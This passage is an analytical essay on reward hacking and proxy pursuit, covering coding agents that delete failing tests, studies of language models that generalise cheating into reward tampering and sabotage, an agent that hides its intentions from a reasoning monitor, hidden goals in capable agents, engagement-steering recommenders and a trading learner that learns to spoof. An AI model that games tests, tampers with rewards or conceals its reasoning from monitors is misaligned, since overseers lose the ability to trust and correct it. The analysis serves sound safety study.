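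A proxy reward and a true reward are a hackable pair if a change of policy can increase the proxy reward while making the true result worse. Suppose someone wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and values each room at 1, but rewards a robot only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and has a true value of 1. Cleaning the other two rooms earns nothing but has a true value of 2, so the pair is hackable. If the robot also earns 1 for the bedroom, the pair is no longer hackable, at least for a robot that simply decides which rooms to clean, because cleaning one room never earns more than cleaning two.

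Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can be random to any degree, two reward functions that rank policies differently are always hackable, unless one of them values every policy equally. Nearly every proxy is therefore hackable in this sense. This is a good reason to choose rewards carefully, but we cannot infer from it that a particular system has exploited its proxy or would do so.

### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

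People who discuss only acting systems can still talk past each other, because they use "reward hacking" for two things.

One is misspecified-reward exploitation, in which training reinforces unwanted behaviour because the reward function scores it highly. Examples are the circling boat and a chatbot that learned to flatter because its reward model scored flattery highly. To establish this, an investigator has to know what the training reward was and how it scored the behaviour, so transcripts from the finished system are not enough.

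The other is task gaming, in which a model cheats on a task given in its instructions, whether or not training ever rewarded that cheat. A coding agent that deletes a failing test is an example. A transcript can be enough to show task gaming, since the term describes what the model did, whatever the reason.

The two failures often occur together. If a training environment rewards passing tests and does not detect deleted ones, training will reinforce deletion, and the released model may keep deleting tests when it works for users. But each failure can also occur without the other. A model may earn a high reward through flattery without gaming any task. Training a model on documents that describe reward hacking can also make it cheat, even though no reward function ever scored a cheat. Some researchers also suspect that sound rewards can make a model generally persistent, which later leads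 it to cheat when a task is too hard.

When a deployed agent deletes a test in a user's project, its weights are normally fixed and it receives no reward, so it is unclear which reward it could be hacking. It may not be following the letter of its instructions either. If the user wrote "debug this and don't cheat", deleting the test breaks that instruction, whereas the boat did exactly what its reward function rewarded.

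This ambiguity affects what people conclude from the evidence. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training selected the behaviour for its effect on the score, whereas in task gaming it may not have. Neither by itself shows whether the running system would change its method if the score depended on something else. A reader who sees both under one name can easily take a transcript of cheating as proof that training rewarded cheating, and then as proof that the model is pursuing reward. The ambiguity also affects the choice of remedy, because repairing a faulty reward function will not remove a habit that the model learned from documents.

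The meanings of "reward hacking" would largely merge for a model that cared about reward itself and could work out how its trainers assign it. Such a model would treat all of training as a task to game. Whether anyone has trained such a model is a separate question, but the term "reward hacking" tends to presuppose that someone has.

### The case for a single account

Some researchers group these failures together on purpose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single explanation, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, for failures ranging from padded answers to sabotaged tests.

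Suppose that the real quality of an answer $y$ to a request $x$ depends on many features $z$, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. An evaluator cannot measure all of them, so it reduces them to a single score,

$$e(x,y) = C(z; x,y),$$

where $C$ stands for the compression. Different kinds of behaviour then receive the same score. A valid proof and an invented argument that looks like one may both get full marks. Training pushes a model towards whatever gets a high score most cheaply, which is often the invented argument. When developers improve the evaluator and train again, the model adapts to the new evaluator as well.

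Wang and colleagues arrange the results in four levels by what the model exploits. The lowest level is surface features, such as length or agreement with the user. The second is ways of skipping the work, such as made-up reasoning that leads to a correct answer. The third is the weaknesses of a particular judge, and the fourth is the environment, as when an agent rewrites a test so that it always passes.

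This account explains why so many different reward schemes fail in similar ways. It also fits the feeding robot, whose reward model scored every attempt from the front just as a sensible one would. The account applies to classifiers too, since a loss computed on scans from two hospitals does not distinguish a rule about lungs from an equally accurate rule about scanners.

Wang and colleagues draw on several experiments for their more controversial claim, that small exploits can grow into something broader. Denison and colleagues trained language-model assistants on a series of tasks that ran from simple forms of gaming to more serious ones. Success at the early forms made later exploitation more likely, and some models went on to tamper with their reward without having been trained to. Taylor and colleagues trained models on demonstrations of harmless-looking cheats, and the models then cheated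 in new ways in new settings and sometimes misbehaved in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models which learned to cheat in a company's real coding environments also became more likely to cooperate with malicious goals and to sabotage work. Baker and colleagues used a second model to catch an agent's cheating by reading its written reasoning. When training penalised the agent for what this monitor found, the agent learned to keep its intentions out of the reasoning but went on cheating.

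These findings bear directly on the premise about pursuit because they concern behaviour outside the situations that produced it. Tampering without being trained to tamper is the kind of unrehearsed means the premise describes. But the "local shortcuts" that Wang and colleagues start from are habits of language models that researchers trained to score well or to imitate cheating, not a classifier's reliance on a background or a metal token. The experiments show one kind of gaming leading to another, but they don't connect shortcuts in a classifier, such as an X-ray network, to the behaviour of an agent.

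Wang and colleagues also acknowledge limits to the results they review. In some of the studies, researchers deliberately implanted the deceptive behaviour, and in others the conflicting goal came from the researchers' instructions to the model. They write that tests of resistance to shutdown are stylised and should not count as direct evidence that deployed systems robustly pursue self-preservation.

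### What a common cause proves

Two effects of one cause can be evidence for each other. If a kitchen pipe bursts, a householder may start to worry about the bathroom pipe, because the burst suggests that the house froze overnight. But if a thermometer has already recorded the frost, the burst adds little evidence about the bathroom pipe. The risk to that pipe then depends mainly on how well it withstands frost.

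The cause that classifiers and agents share is roughly the premise about underdetermination, and hardly anyone doubts it. Suppose that someone is 95% sure of that premise, gives pursuit a 20% chance if underdetermination holds, and gives harm a 50% chance if both hold. The chance that all three are true is

$$0.95 \times 0.20 \times 0.50 = 0.095.$$

Further examples of shortcut learning could raise the 0.95 to 1 at most, which would bring the total to 0.10. Evidence that raised the chance of pursuit from 20% to 60% would triple the original total, to 0.285. These numbers are invented, but with any numbers, more evidence for a premise that is already nearly certain can only slightly raise the probability of the conclusion.

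Because the two failures have a common cause, the same precautions can help with both. Training data that break misleading correlations help classifiers, and they helped the CoinRun agent too. The common cause also gives developers reason to expect that a reward model will contain shortcuts and that a policy trained on it may find them. Whether the policy adapts when someone blocks one of those shortcuts depends on what kind of system it is, which can't be inferred from the common cause.

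### How much an observation should count

An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a particular system actively pursues its proxy, and let $E$ be something that an investigator observes. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

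The left side is the odds on the hypothesis after the observation. The right side is the odds before the observation, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the observation favours the hypothesis.

Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that a coding agent deletes tests because doing so raises its score. The investigator then finds that the agent's results look good but its users are unhappy with the programs. If the chance of finding this is 0.9 whether the agent pursues the score or merely has a bad habit, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4.

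Next, the investigator tells the agent that the scoring program now counts missing tests as failures. Suppose that an agent that pursues the score would then stop deleting tests with probability 0.6, and one that does not would stop with probability 0.1. The first probability is below 1 because the agent might overlook the notice or fail to see what follows from it. The likelihood ratio is 6, so if the agent stops, the odds that it pursues the score become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

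The agent might instead carry on deleting. An agent that pursues the score would do this with probability 0.4, and one that does not would do it with probability 0.9. If the agent carries on, the odds that it pursues the score fall to 1 to 9, or 10%. Whenever one result of a test would raise this probability, the other result has to lower it.

The 0.1 deserves attention, because "does not pursue the score" covers several possibilities. Suppose that in nine cases out of ten it means a fixed habit, which the notice would interrupt 5% of the time. In the tenth case, the agent reads the notice as an order to leave the tests alone and stops 55% of the time. Together these give

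$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.55 = 0.10.$$

A control can rule out much of that second possibility. In some runs, the investigator could give a notice that mentions missing tests but adds that they do not affect the score. An agent that treats any mention of missing tests as an order would stop deleting them in those runs too. Suppose the agent stops only when deletion would lose it points, a pattern with a probability of 0.6 under pursuit and 0.05 otherwise. The likelihood ratio is then 12, which raises the probability of pursuit from 20% to 75%.

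| Observation | Chance if the agent pursues the score | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of pursuit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good results, unhappy users | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 20% |
| Stops deleting after the notice | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 60% |
| Keeps deleting after the notice | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 10% |
| Stops only when deletion costs points | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 75% |

Each row starts from 20%.

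A hundred findings with a likelihood ratio of 1 still leave the odds at 1 to 4, so a long list of classifier failures is no better evidence about whether an agent pursues its score than a single failure is. Even when findings are informative, their likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the findings are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Ten transcripts of one agent deleting tests may all reflect a single habit, in which case they are not independent. Published collections of gamed objectives can show that something happens but not how often, because people add the striking cases and nobody counts the systems that behaved well.

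If a habit and a goal predict a deletion equally well, the probability of a goal stays at 20% after the deletion. Under Morgan's Canon, we shouldn't credit a system with a goal when a simpler process explains its behaviour, but that does not rule a goal out. The objection that "it could just be a shortcut" is therefore a reason not to raise the probability, but not a reason to lower it.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent weaker than the people around it would do well to hide its goals and behave as if it were aligned. If that is right, good behaviour is almost as likely from a capable agent with a bad goal as from a harmless one, so it is only weak evidence that the agent is harmless. This makes the hypothesis of a bad goal difficult to test, but only in systems that can tell when they are being tested and can keep up a pretence. Good behaviour under a well-designed test does count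 against pursuit of a proxy in a simpler system. For a capable one, investigators have to rely more on tests that it would not recognise, experiments that change its training, and evidence about its internal workings.

People who agree on every likelihood ratio can still reach different conclusions. After a result with a likelihood ratio of 6, someone who started from odds of 1 to 99 ends up at about 6%, and someone who started from 1 to 4 ends up at 60%. They may also disagree about what to do. Bengio and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a possible catastrophe justifies caution even when its likelihood is unknown. Someone who accepts that principle can favour strict limits on agents at a probability of 6%. But that argument depends on how bad the outcome would be, and a misread X-ray does not make the outcome more probable.

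## Do recommender systems steer users to raise engagement?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in his book *Human Compatible* that social media feeds change their users in ways that bring in more clicks. The algorithms that fill a feed typically maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. According to Russell, these algorithms learn to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than find items the user already likes, because it is easier to pick items that a predictable user will click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the results.

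If Russell is right, products that much of the world uses every day already actively pursue a proxy. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, forum user zdgroff (2021) quotes the passage and asks for evidence. zdgroff accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave like this, but doubts that current ones do. zdgroff argues that changing people is hard, so any gain from making them more predictable would probably be too small to distinguish from noise, and small compared with the gain from showing them what they would click on anyway. A commenter, reallyeli, offers a simpler explanation: an algorithm that maximises clicks shows people extreme political content because they click on it. This may make them more extreme and lead them to click on still more of it, but that later effect need not have influenced training.

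Both explanations predict the same feed and the same radicalised user. They differ on what would have happened if extreme videos had no effect on people's later behaviour. On Russell's account, there would then have been less pressure in training to favour those videos, whereas on the rival account the pressure would have been the same, because the videos get clicks straight away. Another commenter objected that it makes no difference whether a model radicalises people "intentionally", since changing preferences could be a good way to reduce the loss whatever the model intends. That is a fair point about intentions, but it leaves open whether training selected recommendations for their effect on users, which is the second of the three questions.

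### Three kinds of recommender

Suppose a video service can show a user either a familiar kind of video or an unfamiliar one. The user would click on the familiar video with probability 0.30 and on the unfamiliar one with probability 0.20. But the unfamiliar video would also make the user keener, raising the probability of a click on each later recommendation from 0.30 to 0.35.

A click predictor is a classifier that developers train on records of past recommendations and the clicks that followed. Its loss on each record depends only on whether the user clicked on that item. Suppose a user is more likely to click on a familiar video now, but seeing an unfamiliar one would lead to more clicks later. If the predictor estimates both click probabilities correctly, a service that picks the video with the higher probability will show the familiar one. The unfamiliar video's benefit would appear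 only in later records, which the loss does not connect to the earlier choice.

A contextual bandit learns from the results of its own choices and sometimes shows an item to measure how well it does. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the special case of reinforcement learning in which every episode lasts one step. The method assumes that its past choices do not affect the situations it meets later. In the example, a bandit would try the unfamiliar video a few times, find that it gets fewer clicks, and settle on the familiar one.

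A reinforcement learner with a longer horizon maximises the return, a sum of present and future rewards,

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, adjusts the probability of each recommendation according to the return that followed it, so later clicks count in favour of earlier recommendations. If there are $n$ later recommendations and no discounting, the familiar video is worth $0.30 + 0.30n$ clicks and the unfamiliar one $0.20 + 0.35n$. The unfamiliar video is the better choice as soon as $n$ exceeds 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, three later recommendations are still enough.

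The calculation gives the same result whether the user has acquired a taste for chess or for conspiracy theories, and even if the user's preferences haven't changed at all. As zdgroff points out, a recommender can raise later clicks by introducing someone to a channel they had never heard of, which gives them information without changing what they want.

A long horizon creates the incentive, but the learner still has to discover it. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) describes reinforcement learning algorithms as brittle, sensitive to their settings and in need of a lot of data. Suppose a video raises the probability of a later click from 0.30 to only 0.31. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference $\delta$ in an outcome with variance $\sigma^2$ takes about $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$ people in each of two groups. Here the variance is 0.21, so if each person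 supplies one later observation, each group would need about 33,600 people. A big platform could easily find that many viewers for a popular video, but not for every combination of video and type of user. zdgroff's argument about noise is therefore much stronger for subtle, individual effects than for large ones that many users share.

A short horizon doesn't rule out selection for influence on users either. Krueger and colleagues found that copying the best-performing programs could reveal an incentive that ordinary training had hidden. Companies do something similar in A/B tests, where they give random groups of users different versions of a product and keep the one with better results. If a test lasts several weeks, a version that makes users keener to use the product will have an advantage, even if it only predicts clicks.

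### What YouTube and Facebook deployed

YouTube has used a recommender with a horizon longer than one step. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, adapted REINFORCE to choose among millions of videos. Their system was one of many that proposed candidates, and a separate model ranked these before users saw them. A video that the user did not click on received no reward, and the return covered 4 to 10 hours. The system could therefore get credit for a recommendation that kept someone watching all evening, but not for a change in someone's politics that took months to affect their viewing.

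The engineers trained the recommender on records of what earlier recommenders had shown, which can create a feedback loop. One simulation used ten items, worth from 1 to 10 points, and an old recommender that had shown the worst items most often. A learner that didn't correct for this chose each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old recommender had shown it. It chose the items worth 5 and 6 points 13.6% of the time each, and the best item only 4.5% of the time. When Chen and colleagues made the correction on YouTube, the share of proposals from outside the most-proposed videos nearly tripled. The feedback loop was a fault that made the recommendations worse. The uncorrected system's past choices had been shaping its training data, but training had not favoured those choices for doing so.

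Chen and colleagues then tested a further correction to account for YouTube showing several videos at once. It raised the time users spent watching by 0.85% and lowered the number of videos they watched by 0.16%. Both versions in the test used reinforcement learning with the same reward, so the 0.85% does not measure the benefit of planning ahead. The earlier correction had produced no significant change in viewing time, although users watched 0.53% more videos. None of these tests compared a long horizon with a short one, so they provide no evidence that the system had learned to change its users.

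One remark by Chen sounds more like Russell's account. The New Statesman quotes her telling a 2019 conference, "We can really lead the users towards a different state," in contrast to recommending familiar content. The phrase is less sinister than it sounds, because "state" is a technical term in reinforcement learning for the situation the system is in, which here is the condition of the user. The remark does indicate that at least one of the designers hoped to broaden people's tastes, but it is not evidence that the trained model did so, or that it did so because doing so increased viewing.

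Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications to people's phones. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018) explain in *Horizon* that the company had previously scored each notification by combining predictions of how likely people were to click on it or interact in other ways. The score did not capture effects that appeared long after the notification. The new system estimated the long-term value of sending each notification and of dropping it, and sent it if sending was better by a large enough margin. The system was rewarded when people interacted or were active on Facebook and penalized for each notification it sent, and engineers retrained it daily on people's responses to its decisions.

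In an A/B test, the new system performed as well as the old one at first and overtook it as retraining continued. Learning to influence people would produce this pattern, but Gauci and colleagues give another explanation. A system that learns only from another system's decisions can badly misjudge options that the other system rarely chose, and training on its own decisions corrects this. A commenter on zdgroff's post notes that the paper does not show whether a bandit would have done equally well.

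*Horizon* also describes a tool that checks whether a problem is suitable for reinforcement learning. The tool looks for a feature of the situation that the system's actions change and that predicts reward. If there is none, the engineers can use a bandit instead. Running this check is close to asking the first of the three questions before training begins. However, such a feature may be harmless, since it might be the number of notifications a person has had today.

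### What is known about current systems

Recent industry papers suggest that few deployed recommenders optimise for long-term reward. Matveev and colleagues, most of whom work at AI VK in Moscow, write that companies typically optimise for immediate feedback such as clicks. They mention two deployed systems, OneRec and OxygenREC, that use reinforcement learning on their own recommendations. But the reward in both comes from an existing ranking model, so training aligns the recommendations with that model's scores rather than optimising long-term reward.

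Matveev and colleagues' own recommender, which they tested on past data from a music service, does have a longer horizon. It earns one point if the user likes a track and up to a tenth of a point if the user listens to it. The horizon ends with the listening session, so "long-term satisfaction" in such papers can mean satisfaction within a single session. The discount factor is 0.9, so a like that comes 50 tracks later counts about 0.5% as much as an immediate one.

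Platforms disclose some details of how their recommender systems work. X, formerly Twitter, published source code in 2023, for example. Such code can show which user actions a system predicts and how it combines the predictions, but not whether the trained model has learned a way to influence users, because that depends on the weights and on how users respond.

### Simulated users who can be changed

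Researchers have mostly used simulated users to study what a long-horizon learner would do. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) represented each user's taste as an angle and gave all the users initial tastes close to 130°. Users with tastes near 80° or 270° made less random choices, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The users' tastes drifted towards what they had come to expect from the feed.

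Carroll and colleagues compared a recommender trained by reinforcement learning to plan ahead with one that considered only the next choice. Total engagement per user was 7.49 with the recommender that planned ahead and 5.71 with the other. The recommender that planned ahead also drove users' tastes far from where they had started and concentrated them in one region. Carroll and colleagues then scored the items users chose by their original tastes. The total was 1.99 for the recommender that considered only the next choice and −0.08 for the one that planned ahead, so by their original tastes, the more engaged users were getting nothing of value.

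The short-horizon recommender also changed people's tastes, though less. A change in tastes therefore doesn't prove that a recommender is a long-horizon learner, and shortening the horizon doesn't prevent such changes. Carroll and colleagues had more success with a penalty for moving users away from their original tastes or from the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. Under this penalty, the long-horizon recommender scored 6.21 when judged by users' original tastes. Its engagement fell to 5.28, below even that of the ordinary short-horizon recommender, so a company paid by engagement would have a reason not to adopt the penalty.

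Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a political news recommender in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. It made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Drawing on studies of social media, the researchers also assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 75%.

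The trained recommender used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to identify a user as left-wing. In the second quarter it mainly showed that user right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half it switched to left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not usefully polarise centrists, so it recommended articles that matched their existing preferences.

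The middle phase makes this good evidence of steering, because the recommender showed strong-left users right-wing articles, which they avoid. The rival explanation, that the system shows people what they already click on, cannot account for this. Each right-wing article lowered the recommender's expected clicks by about 0.3, so seven would lower them by 2.1. But if those seven raised a strong-left user's click probability from 0.40 to the limit of 0.75, the recommender could gain up to 5.25 clicks over the last 15 recommendations.

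Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared their recommender with a crude rule that picked at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck with whichever source had done best. The rule earned similar rewards. Training kept producing the steering policy even though it had little advantage. Kasirzadeh and Evans regard this as a reason for more concern, since a safer policy was available with almost no loss of reward. An observer who looked only at total clicks could not have distinguished the steering policy from the crude rule.

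Both simulations assumed that users would change in ways that raise engagement. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a reinforcement learner would act on the incentive to change users. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simple algorithm that provably approaches the best policy, unlike the deep-learning versions used in industry. Their results show that ordinary training can find and use such an incentive if it is large enough and easy enough to learn. Evidence about real people is needed to determine how far they can be changed in this way, and whether a recommender could detect the effect amid everything else that affects their clicks.

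### Experiments on real feeds

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with X users in the United States in the summer of 2023, run without the company's involvement. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. At the end, 4,965 people completed a survey. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

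Switching on X's feed algorithm moved people's opinions to the right on several topics. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, people assigned to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky. Their engagement with X also rose by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, and neither change affected which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

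The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news media. People who saw its selection began following conservative activists and kept following them after the algorithm was switched off. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain the asymmetry, and why an earlier experiment found no political effects from switching off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram.

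Other experiments have found much smaller effects. In a 2025 study in *PNAS*, Liu and colleagues built a video site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They altered YouTube's real recommendations so that some people got a politically slanted choice of videos and others a balanced one. Even heavy slanting had only limited effects on opinions. The exposure was short, so the results do not rule out gradual change over weeks, but they are evidence against the idea that a few skewed recommendations are enough to radicalise people.

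Studies of what people watch on YouTube also tend to favour the rival explanation. The University of Pennsylvania's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* summarises research in which 36% of far-right videos followed another video, while nearly 55% of visits came from other websites, direct searches or the YouTube homepage. This evidence is weaker than it looks because YouTube's algorithm also chooses what goes on the homepage. Reason's *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (2024) reports a study of what happens when a user switches from far-right to more moderate videos. The recommendations beside each video stopped reflecting the earlier preference after about 30 videos, though the homepage took longer. The researchers concluded that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological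 bias* likewise reports that YouTube does not lead the great majority of users to extremist content.

### A campaign that taught the recommender

An experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows how a recommender can respond to its users' behaviour. The platform wanted people to go to bed earlier, so it asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers it was time to sleep. For a week in 2022, it slightly boosted the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. Each user could receive at most one boosted video. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

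The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. During that week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group than in the other, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the boost ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. The users' feeds also changed to include more games, anime and sport, less news, and fewer posts about books.

Luo and colleagues explain this as the recommender detecting tastes that users already had. It had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, so it had rarely shown them any and had little data to correct the estimate. The sleep reminders produced new data, and the platform's regular updates then shifted the feed towards celebrity videos and the categories that usually go with them. This fits the rival explanation of engagement very well, because the system gave people more of what they turned out to click on.

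A change in the users themselves is harder to rule out, because they became more likely to play the videos they were shown in almost every category. Luo and colleagues had said beforehand that such a result would point to a shift in demand, such as advertising can cause, though better matching within each category could also produce it. Either way, people at the platform created the celebrity campaign for their own reasons, and the recommender learned from what followed. It did not give up any clicks to bring about the change.

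### Why an effect on opinion is not enough

The X experiment is strong evidence that a feed can change opinions, but it doesn't settle Russell's broader question, because several processes could have produced the result. A click predictor would promote conservative posts if they attracted many immediate clicks and replies. The company might have set the scoring to favour them, although Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a similar tilt on Twitter in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought it. Or training might have favoured them because people whose opinions had shifted were easier to keep engaged.

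Only in the last of these does the system actively pursue engagement by changing users' opinions. The finding that engagement and conservative views rose together is about equally likely under all three, so it does little to distinguish them. The experiment also didn't measure whether users became more predictable, which is the step that distinguishes Russell's account. It found no effect on hostility between the parties, but that doesn't refute his account, since people can become more predictable without becoming more hostile to their opponents.

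A recommender scored on clicks benefits from more predictable users only if it can use its better predictions to find things they will click on. A user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but produces no clicks. If the system is instead scored on the accuracy of its predictions, as in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed, that user is as good as one who reliably clicks.

zdgroff proposed exposing one group to a recommender, leaving another group alone, and then checking in a common setting whether the first had become more predictable. This would test an important step in Russell's argument. But reallyeli objected that it would reveal nothing about why the algorithm made its recommendations, and suggested a different experiment: let the algorithm choose between an item that people are likely to click on and one that fewer people click on but that polarises those who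 do.

### A test that would tell them apart

To carry out reallyeli's suggestion, a platform would first need to measure the later effects of some items by showing them to randomly chosen users and recording what those users clicked on over the following weeks. It could then pick pairs like the two videos in the earlier example, where one gets more immediate clicks and the other leads to more clicks later. Political videos would raise ethical problems, but a video that gets people hooked on chess would work just as well.

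A recommender that chooses the second video gives up immediate clicks, but it may be doing so to learn about an unpopular item, as bandits and other systems do. To test whether later clicks explain the choice, the platform would need to train a second copy of the recommender in the same way but without the later benefit. It cannot stop a video from affecting people, but it can break the link between the video and later clicks in the training data, for instance by swapping the later rewards of users who had similar histories but saw different videos. If the original recommender kept choosing that video and the second copy did not, the later clicks would explain the choice.

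Kasirzadeh and Evans define the same comparison in theory. Let $\pi$ be the policy that training produced, and $\pi'$ the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. On their definition, a recommender exploits its influence if there is any state $s$ in which

$$\pi(s) \neq \pi'(s).$$

Taken literally, this is too strict to use in practice, because two training runs with different random numbers will usually differ somewhere. An investigator would have to train several copies of each kind and look for differences between the kinds that are larger than those between copies of the same kind.

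The comparison would still not show what had changed in the user. People who watch a chess video may develop a new interest or just learn that a good chess channel exists. To tell which, the platform could describe the channel to another group of users in a plain message and see whether their later clicks rose as much. It could also include videos in the test that make users' choices more consistent without raising the number of clicks. If the recommender gave up immediate clicks to increase engagement, but never just to make choices more consistent, it would still be steering users, but in a different way from the one Russell describes.

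The platform could test for run-time adaptation by freezing the weights and then removing the reward for keeping people interested in chess, perhaps by taking the chess channels off the site. A policy with a fixed tendency to recommend the introductory video would keep recommending it. A policy that could detect the change and was choosing the video for its later effects should stop, and might begin to promote another hobby.

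### The company's metric and the model's behaviour

People decide what counts as engagement. On the platform that Luo and colleagues studied, the ranking score combines predictions of how long someone will watch a video and whether they will like or share it, and the company sets the weights according to its business goals. Facebook's engineers chose to reward activity and penalise notifications. Even if its model only predicts clicks, a company can pursue engagement deliberately. Its staff can understand what the product does to its users and try something else when a feature stops working.

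The remedy depends on the cause. If a click predictor promotes outrage because outrage gets clicks, the company would have to change what it rewards. Shortening the predictor's horizon will not help, because it is already as short as it can be. If a long-horizon learner moves people towards profitable tastes, a better metric might only change which tastes are profitable. The company may also need to limit how much it rewards the learner for later effects, or penalise shifts in taste, as Carroll and colleagues did.

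| Type of recommender | Do the outputs influence later engagement? | Did training select them for that influence? | Does the running system adapt to keep engagement up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click predictor | Yes, once it chooses what people see | No, unless the company selects versions by their later results | It follows the user's recent clicks, without regard to later effects |
| Contextual bandit | Yes | No, with the same exception | It learns which items get immediate clicks |
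| Long-horizon reinforcement learner | Yes | Yes in the simulations; not established for YouTube or Facebook | Not tested with frozen weights |

The last column is hard to fill in because many recommenders keep training while in use. The short-video platform's system changed its feed after the sleep campaign by updating itself on new data, which is further training rather than run-time adaptation. A frozen recommender can also change what it shows from one minute to the next, since its input includes the user's history. This adapts the feed to the user's tastes, as people expect.

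Matveev and colleagues tested something closer to run-time adaptation. They trained a separate model to predict how users would respond, and had the recommender simulate several futures before choosing the track that led to the highest predicted return. More simulation raised the predicted return without changing the recommender's weights. So far they have tested this only on recorded data and simulated responses. But if the user model included how users' tastes could change, such a system could predict that showing an unfamiliar video would increase engagement later, even if its training had never rewarded that choice.

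## Trading and pricing algorithms that learn to move the market

Profit is a proxy too, though less obviously than clicks, because a firm that trades shares or sells petrol does want money. The firm presumably also wants to make it lawfully, and regulators and other investors want it made without damage to the market. Measured profit doesn't reflect these conditions, so a dollar earned by misleading other traders counts the same as one earned by knowing more than they do.

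Financial software can also fail without influencing the market. Suppose a program learns from ten years of prices that a certain share rises after wet Tuesdays. The pattern is a coincidence, so the program will forecast poorly on new data. This is overfitting, a cruder failure than shortcut learning because an ordinary test set would reveal it. In both kinds of failure, the program's forecasts had no effect on the prices it learned from, and it does nothing to make those forecasts come true.

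A program that trades is in a different position, because its orders move the price. Suppose a share costs \$100, a trader knows that it is worth \$101, and each share in an order raises the price of the whole order by a tenth of a cent. An order for $x$ shares then earns

$$(1 - 0.001x)\,x$$

dollars. An order for 1,000 shares pushes the price up to \$101 and earns nothing. The best order is for 500 shares, which earns \$250. A trading program therefore has to allow for its influence on the price just to trade competently, and that is harmless in itself. The cases that worry regulators are those in which a program profits by influencing other traders, either by deceiving them or by discouraging them from competing.

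### A program that learned to spoof

Spoofing is placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone can accept them. A trader who already owns shares might place large buy orders slightly below the current price. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their own bids. The trader then sells at the higher price and cancels the buy orders.

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, put a Q-learning program into a simulated stock market with about a thousand other traders, some of which predicted price moves from the order book, the list of unfilled orders. The program could buy immediately, place buy orders slightly below the price, refresh or cancel them, sell, or do nothing. Its reward was the gain or loss when it sold its shares, minus a small fee for each request to the exchange.

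Byrd also needed a way to recognise spoofing, so he wrote a spoofing program by hand and trained a neural network to tell the program's sequences of 20 actions from those of honest traders. This detector gives each sequence a score between 0 and 1.

| Trader | Its mean profit | Mean detector score | Mean result for order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest program | \$517 | 0.000 | −\$1,654 |
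| Hand-written spoofing program | \$48,627 | 0.842 | −\$158,853 |
| Learner that can only buy immediately, sell or wait | \$405 | 0.000 | −\$1,776 |
| Learner with all the actions | \$61,764 | 0.755 | −\$756,587 |
| Learner with all the actions and a shaped reward | \$19,987 | 0.072 | −\$86,130 |

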